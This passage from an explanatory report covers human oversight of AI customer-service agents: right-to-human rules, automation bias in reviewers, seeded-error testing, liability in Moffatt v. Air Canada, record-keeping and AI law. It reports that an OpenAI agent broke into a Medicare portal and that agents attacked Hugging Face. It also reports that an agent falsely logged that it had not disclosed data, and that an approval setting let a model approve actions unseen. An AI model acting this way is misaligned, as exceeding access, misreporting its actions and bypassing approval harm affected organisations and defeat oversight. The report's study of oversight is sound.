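The single step could be a button, a voice command or a menu option. Customers would not have to explain why they want a person or go through more automated stages first, as Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* adds that a company without the required route to a person would be presumed to be acting deceptively unless it could show otherwise. Companies would have to keep machine-readable records of the conversations for at least three years, which would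 help testers but also mean storing a great deal of personal information. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for repeated violations.

The rule was still a proposal in late November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). National Law Review and La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana* give 19 November as the date of the public hearing, but Legal 500 gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline. Even if the city adopts the rule, the invented airline might not have to comply. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rule would not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks. National Law Review treats whether it would cover banks as an open question.

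California has gone further by passing a law, AB 1609. PYMNTS reports that it was signed on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of a request or book a call back within one business day. A company that makes a reasonable effort complies even if it misses the 15 minutes. Customers cannot enforce the law themselves, but public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The Bank of Israel's *Provision of a professional human telephone response* (2025) is a numbered instruction on the same subject.

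Samuel Levine, who heads the New York department, argues that companies have used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI will make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Business groups object that the rules are vague and costly. Steven Fulop of the Partnership for New York City, a business organisation, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. That is a fair criticism of the ban on unhelpful answers, and companies that report containment as success face the same difficulty. The criticism is weaker against the transfer requirement, because an inspector can check whether the button exists and works.

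The law professor Adam Levitin doubts that an employee who has to follow a script or lacks the authority to fix the problem will help, and he warns that the cost may raise prices. In the formula above, an employee without authority has an error rate close to the agent's, so the review costs money and prevents few errors. This is a reason to give the employees who answer the phone more authority. If the button raised the refund agent's escalation rate from 12% to 20%, the extra 800 cases would take 80 hours and cost $4,800 a month, or 48 cents per conversation. The cost would be higher for a company whose cases take longer.

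The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed time limit would push employees to end calls quickly to reach the next customer. This is plausible, since measuring only waiting time gives staff a reason to hurry, just as measuring only containment gives the agent a reason to avoid handing customers to a person. The airline can check whether calls are being rushed by comparing how many problems employees solve before and after the limit applies.

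A customer's right to reach a person is fairly simple to test. Simulated customers can ask for a person in different words and at different points, including just after the agent has made a correct offer. The tester counts the automated steps between the request and the transfer, notes whether the agent demanded a reason or tried to change the customer's mind, and measures the wait. Under a single-step rule, one attempt to avoid the transfer is a failure, even if the agent could have solved the problem.

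## Whether human review catches the agent's errors

The human reviewer is part of the agent system, and the airline can measure her error rate as it would a guard's. When Omar Haddad's $450 refund waits for approval, she can wrongly approve or wrongly reject it. The escalation formula depends on how often employees decide correctly, and READY's results were based on an assumed rate of 90%.

Having a person click "approve" is only nominal oversight unless that person would notice a bad action and could stop it. This takes information, time, competence and authority.

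| Condition | How approval fails without it |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows "Refund $450, flexible ticket" but not the booking record, which lists a nonrefundable fare |
| Time | The employee has 40 seconds and needs three minutes to check the fare rule |
| Competence | She has never learned which fee applies to which ticket |
| Authority | Her manager reverses rejections that slow the queue |

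A reviewer's authority also depends on the software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead. The airline can check which one it has by rejecting a test payment and seeing whether any money moves.

Sometimes no person approves an action, even when the agent's settings call for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Claude, on its "Needs approval" setting, sometimes let a language model approve an action without telling the user. The example was only an email draft, but a deployer who relied on the setting would have overestimated how much people reviewed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes more generally that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than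 its configuration states.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention after many warnings or requests that needed no action. It builds up over a shift, while automation bias can mislead a reviewer on her first case. Sending her fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it won't make wrong answers look less plausible.

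An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), shows how large automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists normally gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, but only 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

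The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. An airline that lets employees approve a refund with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it is therefore encouraging approval.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work than among paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and right advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't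 change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is less reassuring than it looks beside the radiologists' results. The pathology experts had also committed to an estimate before they saw the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. The airline could copy this by having the employee work out Haddad's refund before the screen shows the agent's figure, though this would slow the review.

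### Experiments with agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of the recent tests. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as alert fatigue would predict. An automatic check that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 89% of the same commands.

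Anthropic used this result to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so mistakes had few consequences for them. An employee who approves real payments may well be more careful. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports a worse result for the check, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In that post, Anthropic warns against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

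Mistakes are harder to catch when nothing on the screen looks dangerous. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required minimum, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. But they examined a risk related to the task's requirements in only 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and understood what the evidence meant in 30. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be an employee who carefully confirms Haddad's name, card and travel date when the error is in the fee.

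In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the airline can't rely on reviewers to say which approvals were doubtful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defects they found, so the figures don't prove that slower review would catch more.

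After the first three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had scored. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that reviewers should be told about the defects they miss. A visible failure had a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure, so it is weak evidence.

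These tasks were short and artificial. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and a team of agents through real laboratory work. The person detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in a third. The person could have caught more alone, because other agents often caught an error first.

### How often people approve in ordinary use

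Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The same users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that 47.7% of surveyed software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and that one interviewee described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely.

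Users' approval habits change with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users turn off manual approval entirely in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the time users have had 750 sessions. But The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *SWE-chat* (2026), which uses independent data, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5–5.2% of turns and more often corrected it after it had finished.

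None of these figures measures how many errors got past review. The users are also programmers, who can choose their own settings and often undo a mistake, whereas a refund employee approves payments to strangers under someone else's rules.

### A seeded-error test for the refund agent

A seeded-error test measures reviewers by slipping known mistakes into their ordinary work. Suppose the refund agent sends 600 large refunds a month for approval, and 2% of them are wrong. An audit of 100 real approvals would contain about two errors. Jarmak points out that with two defects in a sample, one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The airline therefore needs to add errors of its own:

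1. The tester builds realistic cases with invented passengers. Some are correct. Others contain one error each, such as last year's fee, a nonrefundable fare or a second refund on the same booking.
2. The software mixes them into the normal queue with the same layout and the agent's usual explanation. It blocks every test payment, whatever the employee decides.
3. The airline tells employees that such tests take place, but not when or which cases they are.
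4. The tester runs the test at normal load and at peak, and records detections, false rejections and time per case.

The test cases should be spread over several months, because an employee who meets a wrong refund every few minutes will look harder than usual. The results might be:

| | Normal load | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds caught | 42 of 60 (70%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Right refunds rejected | 6 of 200 (3%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
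| Average time per case | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

With 60 errors at each load, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 57–80% and 29–53%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At these error rates, the approval rate would rise only from about 96% to 97%, so the airline would hardly notice the drop from that figure.

False rejections deserve as much attention as missed errors. At normal load, employees reviewing 600 refunds a month would stop about eight of the 12 wrong ones and reject about 18 of the 588 right ones. A rejected refund should therefore get a second review before anyone refuses the customer.

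The detection rate depends largely on which errors the tester seeds. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, it ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tester should take errors from the agent's real trajectories and report detection separately for each kind. If nearly every employee misses the outdated fee, the screen probably doesn't show the current one, and retraining individuals won't help.

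### Comparing ways to review

The evidence on review designs is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field divided between controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks and largely conceptual arguments.

**Short summary or full log.** In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the full log, and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the log.

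The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right ones. The new display made people faster when they found an error (230 seconds instead of 271), but it also raised their average confidence when they missed one, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

In an earlier trial by the same team, people recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The approval screen for Haddad's refund should therefore show the fare type and fee beside the records they came from, because "I verified the customer and checked the fare rule" would reassure the employee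 even if the agent had done both badly.

A review step can let people edit the agent's plan as well as approve or reject it. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code also suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. Neither finding shows that editing catches more errors, since people may reject a safe plan because they want something else. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tracking how often reviewers edit proposals, but this is advice, not a test result. Letting the employee change $450 to $440 would at least spare Haddad a rejection over a $10 error.

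**Every case or a sample.** None of the experiments above compared reviewing every case with reviewing a sample, but the airline can compare them using its own test results. Suppose employees have 20 hours a month to review the 600 refunds. If they spend two minutes on each and catch 40% of errors, they stop about five of the 12 wrong refunds. If they spend six minutes on each of 200 random cases and catch 70%, they stop about three. If risk rules pick the 200 cases and those contain nine of the errors, they stop about six. Sampling therefore prevents more errors than full review only if the selection is good. A random sample is still useful for estimating the agent's error rate, and that review can happen after payment.

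Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but they rarely are. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. Human reviewers would have stopped about 16 of those if their misses had been unrelated to the program's, but they stopped only six, which raised the combined detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Two employees who look at the same screen may miss even more of the same errors. It seems sensible to hide the first decision from the second reviewer, and a test with deliberately planted errors would show whether paying a second reviewer improves detection at all.

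### Whether approval mainly provides someone to blame

A sceptic could say that reviewers are useful to the airline even if they catch nothing, because it can blame them for the agent's errors. When a wrong refund goes out, the log shows an employee's name beside it, and the manager who gave her 30 cases an hour can call it her mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues observe that people can remain formally responsible for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual logs and summaries create "an illusion of accountability".

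The objection holds even if managers mean well. If an approval step catches one error in seven and records the reviewer's name every time, it will shift blame down to the reviewers. It may also weaken managers' reasons to fix the agent, since someone already appears to be at fault for each failure.

The strongest reply is that this argument counts against human approval only when nobody measures how well it works, and that measuring it can shift blame back to managers. Suppose the airline's tests show that employees catch 40% of wrong refunds at peak times. The airline then knows that they will miss the other 60%, and it can't fairly blame any one of those misses on an employee's carelessness. Whoever set the workload accepted that miss rate. Removing the employee wouldn't make managers more responsible, and it would take away the one person who might notice that a passenger's story doesn't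 fit the record. Reviewers can also improve, as the second half of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests.

The reply fails if the airline never runs the test, and an airline that wants a scapegoat has good reason not to run it. Until the airline produces a detection rate, an outside evaluator can give the approval step no credit and calculate the expected losses as if every wrong refund went through. The airline then gains nothing in the evaluation from adding the approver's name to the log, whatever the law requires of her.

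## Who answers for what the agent did

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain an outcome, correct it and bear its consequences. An approver's name in a log doesn't show whether she caused the error, whether preventing it was her job, or whether she owes the customer anything. People use "responsible" for all three, so a company can truthfully deny responsibility in one sense while a customer is asking about another.

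| Sense | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Would the outcome have been different without this party's action or omission? | Reruns with one thing changed |
| Responsibility for a task | Whose job was it to get this right? | Job descriptions and contracts |
| Answerability | Who must explain the outcome to the person affected and put it right? | The relationship with that person |
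| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty? | Law and contracts |
| Traceability | Can anyone find out what happened? | The stored record |

### One refused refund and four parties

Suppose Omar Haddad's cancellation had gone differently. He cancels his flexible ticket 48 hours before departure. The current rule requires 24 hours' notice, so the airline owes him $450. Last year's rule required 72 hours, and the airline never deleted the archived article that states it. The platform vendor, which supplies the harness and the article search, updates the search, and archived articles start to appear in the results. The model developer has just released a new version, which relies on the archived article more often than the old version did. The agent refuses the refund. The airline has an employee confirm every refusal above $300, but her screen shows only "72 hours' notice required,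 48 given". She confirms after 30 seconds, and Haddad gets nothing.

Testers can estimate how much each cause contributed by rerunning the case. Suppose the agent proposes a refusal in 18 of 20 runs with everything as it was, in 6 of 20 with the old model, and in none with the old search or without the archived article. The model update tripled the chance of a refusal, while either the vendor or the airline could have prevented it. These contributions can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%, because restoring the old search and deleting the article would each have been enough. The employee's contribution needs a separate test, in which colleagues see the same screen. If nine in ten of them also confirm the refusal, a different reviewer would probably have made no difference, but a better screen might have helped.

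| Party | Causal contribution | Task | Answerable to | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its new version relied on the old article more often | Announce new versions and known changes | Its business customers | Little, if its contracts limit what it owes |
| Platform vendor | Its search returned archived articles | Keep archived articles out of the results | The airline | Perhaps damages to the airline |
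| Airline | It kept the old article and designed the screen | Maintain the policy and test updates | Haddad | $450 to Haddad |
| Reviewer | She confirmed the refusal | Check refusals with the information she has | Her manager | Almost certainly none to Haddad |

The airline owes Haddad the money because it sold him a refundable ticket, and it would owe the same amount even if the vendor had made every mistake. The failure of the vendor's search may explain what went wrong and give the airline good reason to claim against the vendor, but the airline still has to pay Haddad, who has no contract with the vendor and can't see its logs.

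The airline also has to make one particular person answerable, or each department can refer Haddad to another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks from their own use of AI. For the refund agent, that executive should be able to change the policy, the reviewers' workload and the contract with the vendor, because the refusal Haddad received involved all three.

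### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

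Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and said it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a much-repeated phrase that is his description of the airline's argument. He replied that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there.

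Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and the reliance must have caused a loss. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

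He reached this result without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. The tribunal could decide who was liable to the customer without working out which supplier or component had caused the wrong answer.

Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in total. The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two addition errors. The decision gives the total for the two tickets as $1,630.36 when it should be $1,640.36, and the total for the reduced outbound fare and its taxes as $474.23 when it should be $464.23. Readers can find both errors because the decision lists every component. A good record of an agent's refund decision should allow the same kind of check.

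The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* gives the tribunal's limit as $5,000. Other tribunals and courts don't have to follow it, although Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court. Rivers also rejected Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms because the airline never submitted them as evidence. An airline that submitted suitable terms might do better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, reads the case as an incremental step from earlier law, which had made people liable for their pre-programmed tools.

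Moffatt sued only the airline. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, raised the question of whether a supplier can also be liable to the people its automated system affects. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that Workday was liable under anti-discrimination law as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. It also concerned employment law, so it would not by itself help Haddad sue the platform vendor. But it suggests that a vendor whose software takes over a customer's decisions can't assume that only the customer will face claims.

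### Binding duties on a customer-service agent

Much of the law that applies to a refund agent doesn't mention AI. The consumer rules in the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect on 6 April 2025. They ban companies from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions, including decisions about using contractual rights. A false statement that Haddad cancelled too late could break these rules whether an employee or an agent wrote it. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

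In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices but exempts airlines, which answer to the Department of Transportation under a similar ban. A shop using the same agent would answer to the Federal Trade Commission.

Since 25 May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Lawyers could disagree about whether refusing $450 is significant enough for the restriction to apply. The refusal denies Haddad a contractual right, but less is at stake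 than in a decision about a mortgage or a job.

Adding a reviewer doesn't automatically take the decision outside this rule. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. An agent's proposed refusals might also count as automated decisions if employees confirm nearly all of them. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data, so telling someone only that the system found them ineligible would not be enough.

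Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The airline may be the provider, because the term includes a company that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer must also tell people if the system infers their emotions from biometric data. That would cover a telephone agent that detects anger in a customer's voice, but not one that detects it in a written message.

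The Act's heavier duties on deployers, such as human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months, apply only to high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary refund agent is in neither group.

The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It covers only injury, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes, so Haddad couldn't use it to recover $450. The passenger whose insulin is in her lost bag might have a claim if a defective agent failed to pass on her message and she became ill. If the defendant then withheld evidence that a court had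 ordered it to disclose, the court would presume that the product was defective.

### Singapore's framework and the division of work

These laws mostly leave the airline to divide the work among its staff and suppliers. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the source of the four levels of autonomy described earlier, offers advice on how to divide it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates the launch to 22 January. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 organisations, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes the framework as a set of guidelines. It is voluntary, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

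According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, companies following the framework should define roles in their internal policies, give users enough information to hold them accountable, and settle how they share risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that version 1.5 also separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers or app developers. For the refund agent, the platform vendor would answer for how the search treats archived articles, and whoever built the agent on the platform would answer for which articles it can search. If the airline built the agent, it has both the developer's and the deployer's tasks.

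Version 1.5 also recommends managing changes carefully, so that small modifications don't have larger effects elsewhere. Rerunning the airline's refund tests after the search update would have helped Haddad. To detect automation bias, the framework suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A response time of 30 seconds would be a more useful warning than the override rate, which hardly changed in the earlier example of seeded errors when reviewers began to miss most of the errors.

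Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how Dayos, a Singapore automation company, put some of this into practice with an agent that handles internal IT requests. For each type of request, Dayos assesses how severe the impact could be, how reversible the action is, and whether human oversight is feasible.

| Tier | Type of action | What the agent may do |
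|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low severity and fully reversible, such as a password reset | Act alone, with biweekly audits |
| 2 | Moderate severity and partly reversible | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, but act only with a person's approval |
| 3 | High severity and hard to reverse, such as a change of permissions | Nothing |

The scheme is easy to copy, but its results depend on how the company classifies each action. Resetting a password is harmless when the right employee asks, but if an impostor asks, the reset gives him the account, and a second reset won't undo what he read there. The assessment should therefore include the identity check. The tiers also determine only who decides. Nobody approves an action in tier 1, so the company needs to name someone who will answer for the mistakes an audit finds there.

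An outside assessor can check whether each party did the work assigned to it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a matrix of each party's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, along with interviews to find out whether the parties carried them out. They call this assurance and distinguish it from an audit, which mainly examines outcomes after deployment, because assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes. They tried the method on a tool that tags business documents and one that allocates housing, and interviewed experts about the method. They describe their evidence as early, and neither system was a customer-service agent.

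The interviews would suit the refund agent because they can expose a task that everyone thinks is someone else's job. The assessor could ask the vendor and the airline separately who keeps outdated articles out of the search. If each names the other, the assessor has found the fault before it harms a customer.

### The record needed to reconstruct a decision

Haddad's case is traceable only if someone kept the right information at the time. The booking database shows that he received no refund, but not why.

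| What to keep | In Haddad's case | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The new release | Whether the model update mattered |
| Instructions and harness version | The text and software in use that day | Whether someone had changed the agent's orders |
| Policy version | The current 24-hour rule and its start date | What the right decision was |
| Retrieved data | Both fare articles, in the order the search returned them, and the booking as it then stood | What the agent had to go on |
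| Tool calls and results | The booking lookup and the search query | What the agent did, or failed to do |
| Permissions and guards | The $300 limit, the rules in force and any blocked calls | What the agent could have done |
| Approvals | The employee, her 30 seconds and the screen she saw | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Messages | The refusal that Haddad received | Whether he got a true explanation |

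The agent's own explanation can't replace these items. In the Singapore and Korea evaluation, an agent revealed a customer's risk flags and immediately afterward recorded that it had not. The airline also can't count on replaying the conversation later, because the same model can produce a different answer to the same input, and its developer may have withdrawn that version. The record should therefore contain what the agent received and produced, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

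Different companies may hold different parts of the record. The developer knows exactly which model version ran, the vendor has the search results, and the airline has the booking and the approval. They need a shared reference number for each conversation, and the airline needs a contractual right to get its suppliers' records before the suppliers delete them.

The airline can test traceability by picking 20 past refusals and giving the stored records to someone who did not work on the system. She has to determine which rule the agent applied, which facts it relied on, who approved the refusal and whether it was right. If she could do this for only 14, the airline couldn't explain the other six to a customer or a court.

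A company doesn't necessarily benefit from having no evidence. Moffatt remembered an employee quoting a bereavement fare of about $380, and Air Canada produced no evidence of a different fare. Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped the airline and used Moffatt's figure.

### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A complete record conflicts with data minimisation. It copies the customer's itinerary, and any illness or bereavement she mentioned, to a place where more staff and suppliers might see them. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they hold and how long they hold it, but also to be able to demonstrate that they follow its rules.

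The airline can reduce the conflict by storing references instead of copies. For a fare article, it needs only a version number and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone edits the text, the hash will almost certainly change. This works for a booking only if the database keeps old versions. Otherwise, if someone later corrected the booking, the reference would lead an investigator to facts the agent never saw.

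A company can also delete different parts of its conversation records at different times. New York City's proposed rule would require keeping every conversation for three years, which at 10,000 conversations a month means storing about 360,000. A 90-day limit would reduce that to about 30,000, but 90 days is short for a dispute. Moffatt's screenshot reached Air Canada 86 days after the chat, and the tribunal decided the case 460 days after it. A rule that suspends deletion when a customer complains would have saved the conversation, because Moffatt first applied for the refund within a week.

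Some customers will learn only after six months that a refusal was wrong, so the airline could keep a smaller record for longer, with the rule version, the facts the decision depended on, the result and the approver. In Haddad's case, "72-hour rule applied, 48 hours' notice given" would expose the mistake without his messages. That record wouldn't show whether the agent had also misled him, so the airline would give up some traceability for privacy. Where a law sets a minimum period, the airline has to keep the required records that long and can only restrict who may read them.

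### The Medicare portal and the delay in reporting

Even a complete record is useful only once someone looks at it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, drawing on emails and messages that a minister released to parliament.

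| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
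| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of it | 92 |

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It had first failed to get non-public data from another agency. According to OpenAI's email, the agent then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

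OpenAI had kept enough data to reconstruct the break-in, but took up to 54 days to discover it. It did so through a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. The portal's operator didn't detect the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

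OpenAI then waited at least 29 more days before notifying the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it investigated. Services Australia couldn't fix the vulnerability until it knew about it, and it took only four days to confirm the vulnerability after noticing the email.

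OpenAI added to the delay by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message waited almost 36 hours. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The agency was also slow to report the breach, and senior officials did not learn of it until nine days after the email arrived.

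OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. The apology is one way of answering for the incident, but legal liability is less clear. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that the access was lawful. In September, Marles had said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law.

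The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Another is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

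A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident would solve only part of the problem. The GDPR gives companies 72 hours from that point to report most breaches of personal data to the regulator. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, a similar rule for agents would have cut its delay after discovery from 29 days to three. But the 54 days before discovery would not have changed, so the agency would still have waited 57 days. Such a deadline can even reward a company for not looking for incidents, so the law also needs a duty to monitor agents or a penalty for unreasonably late discovery.

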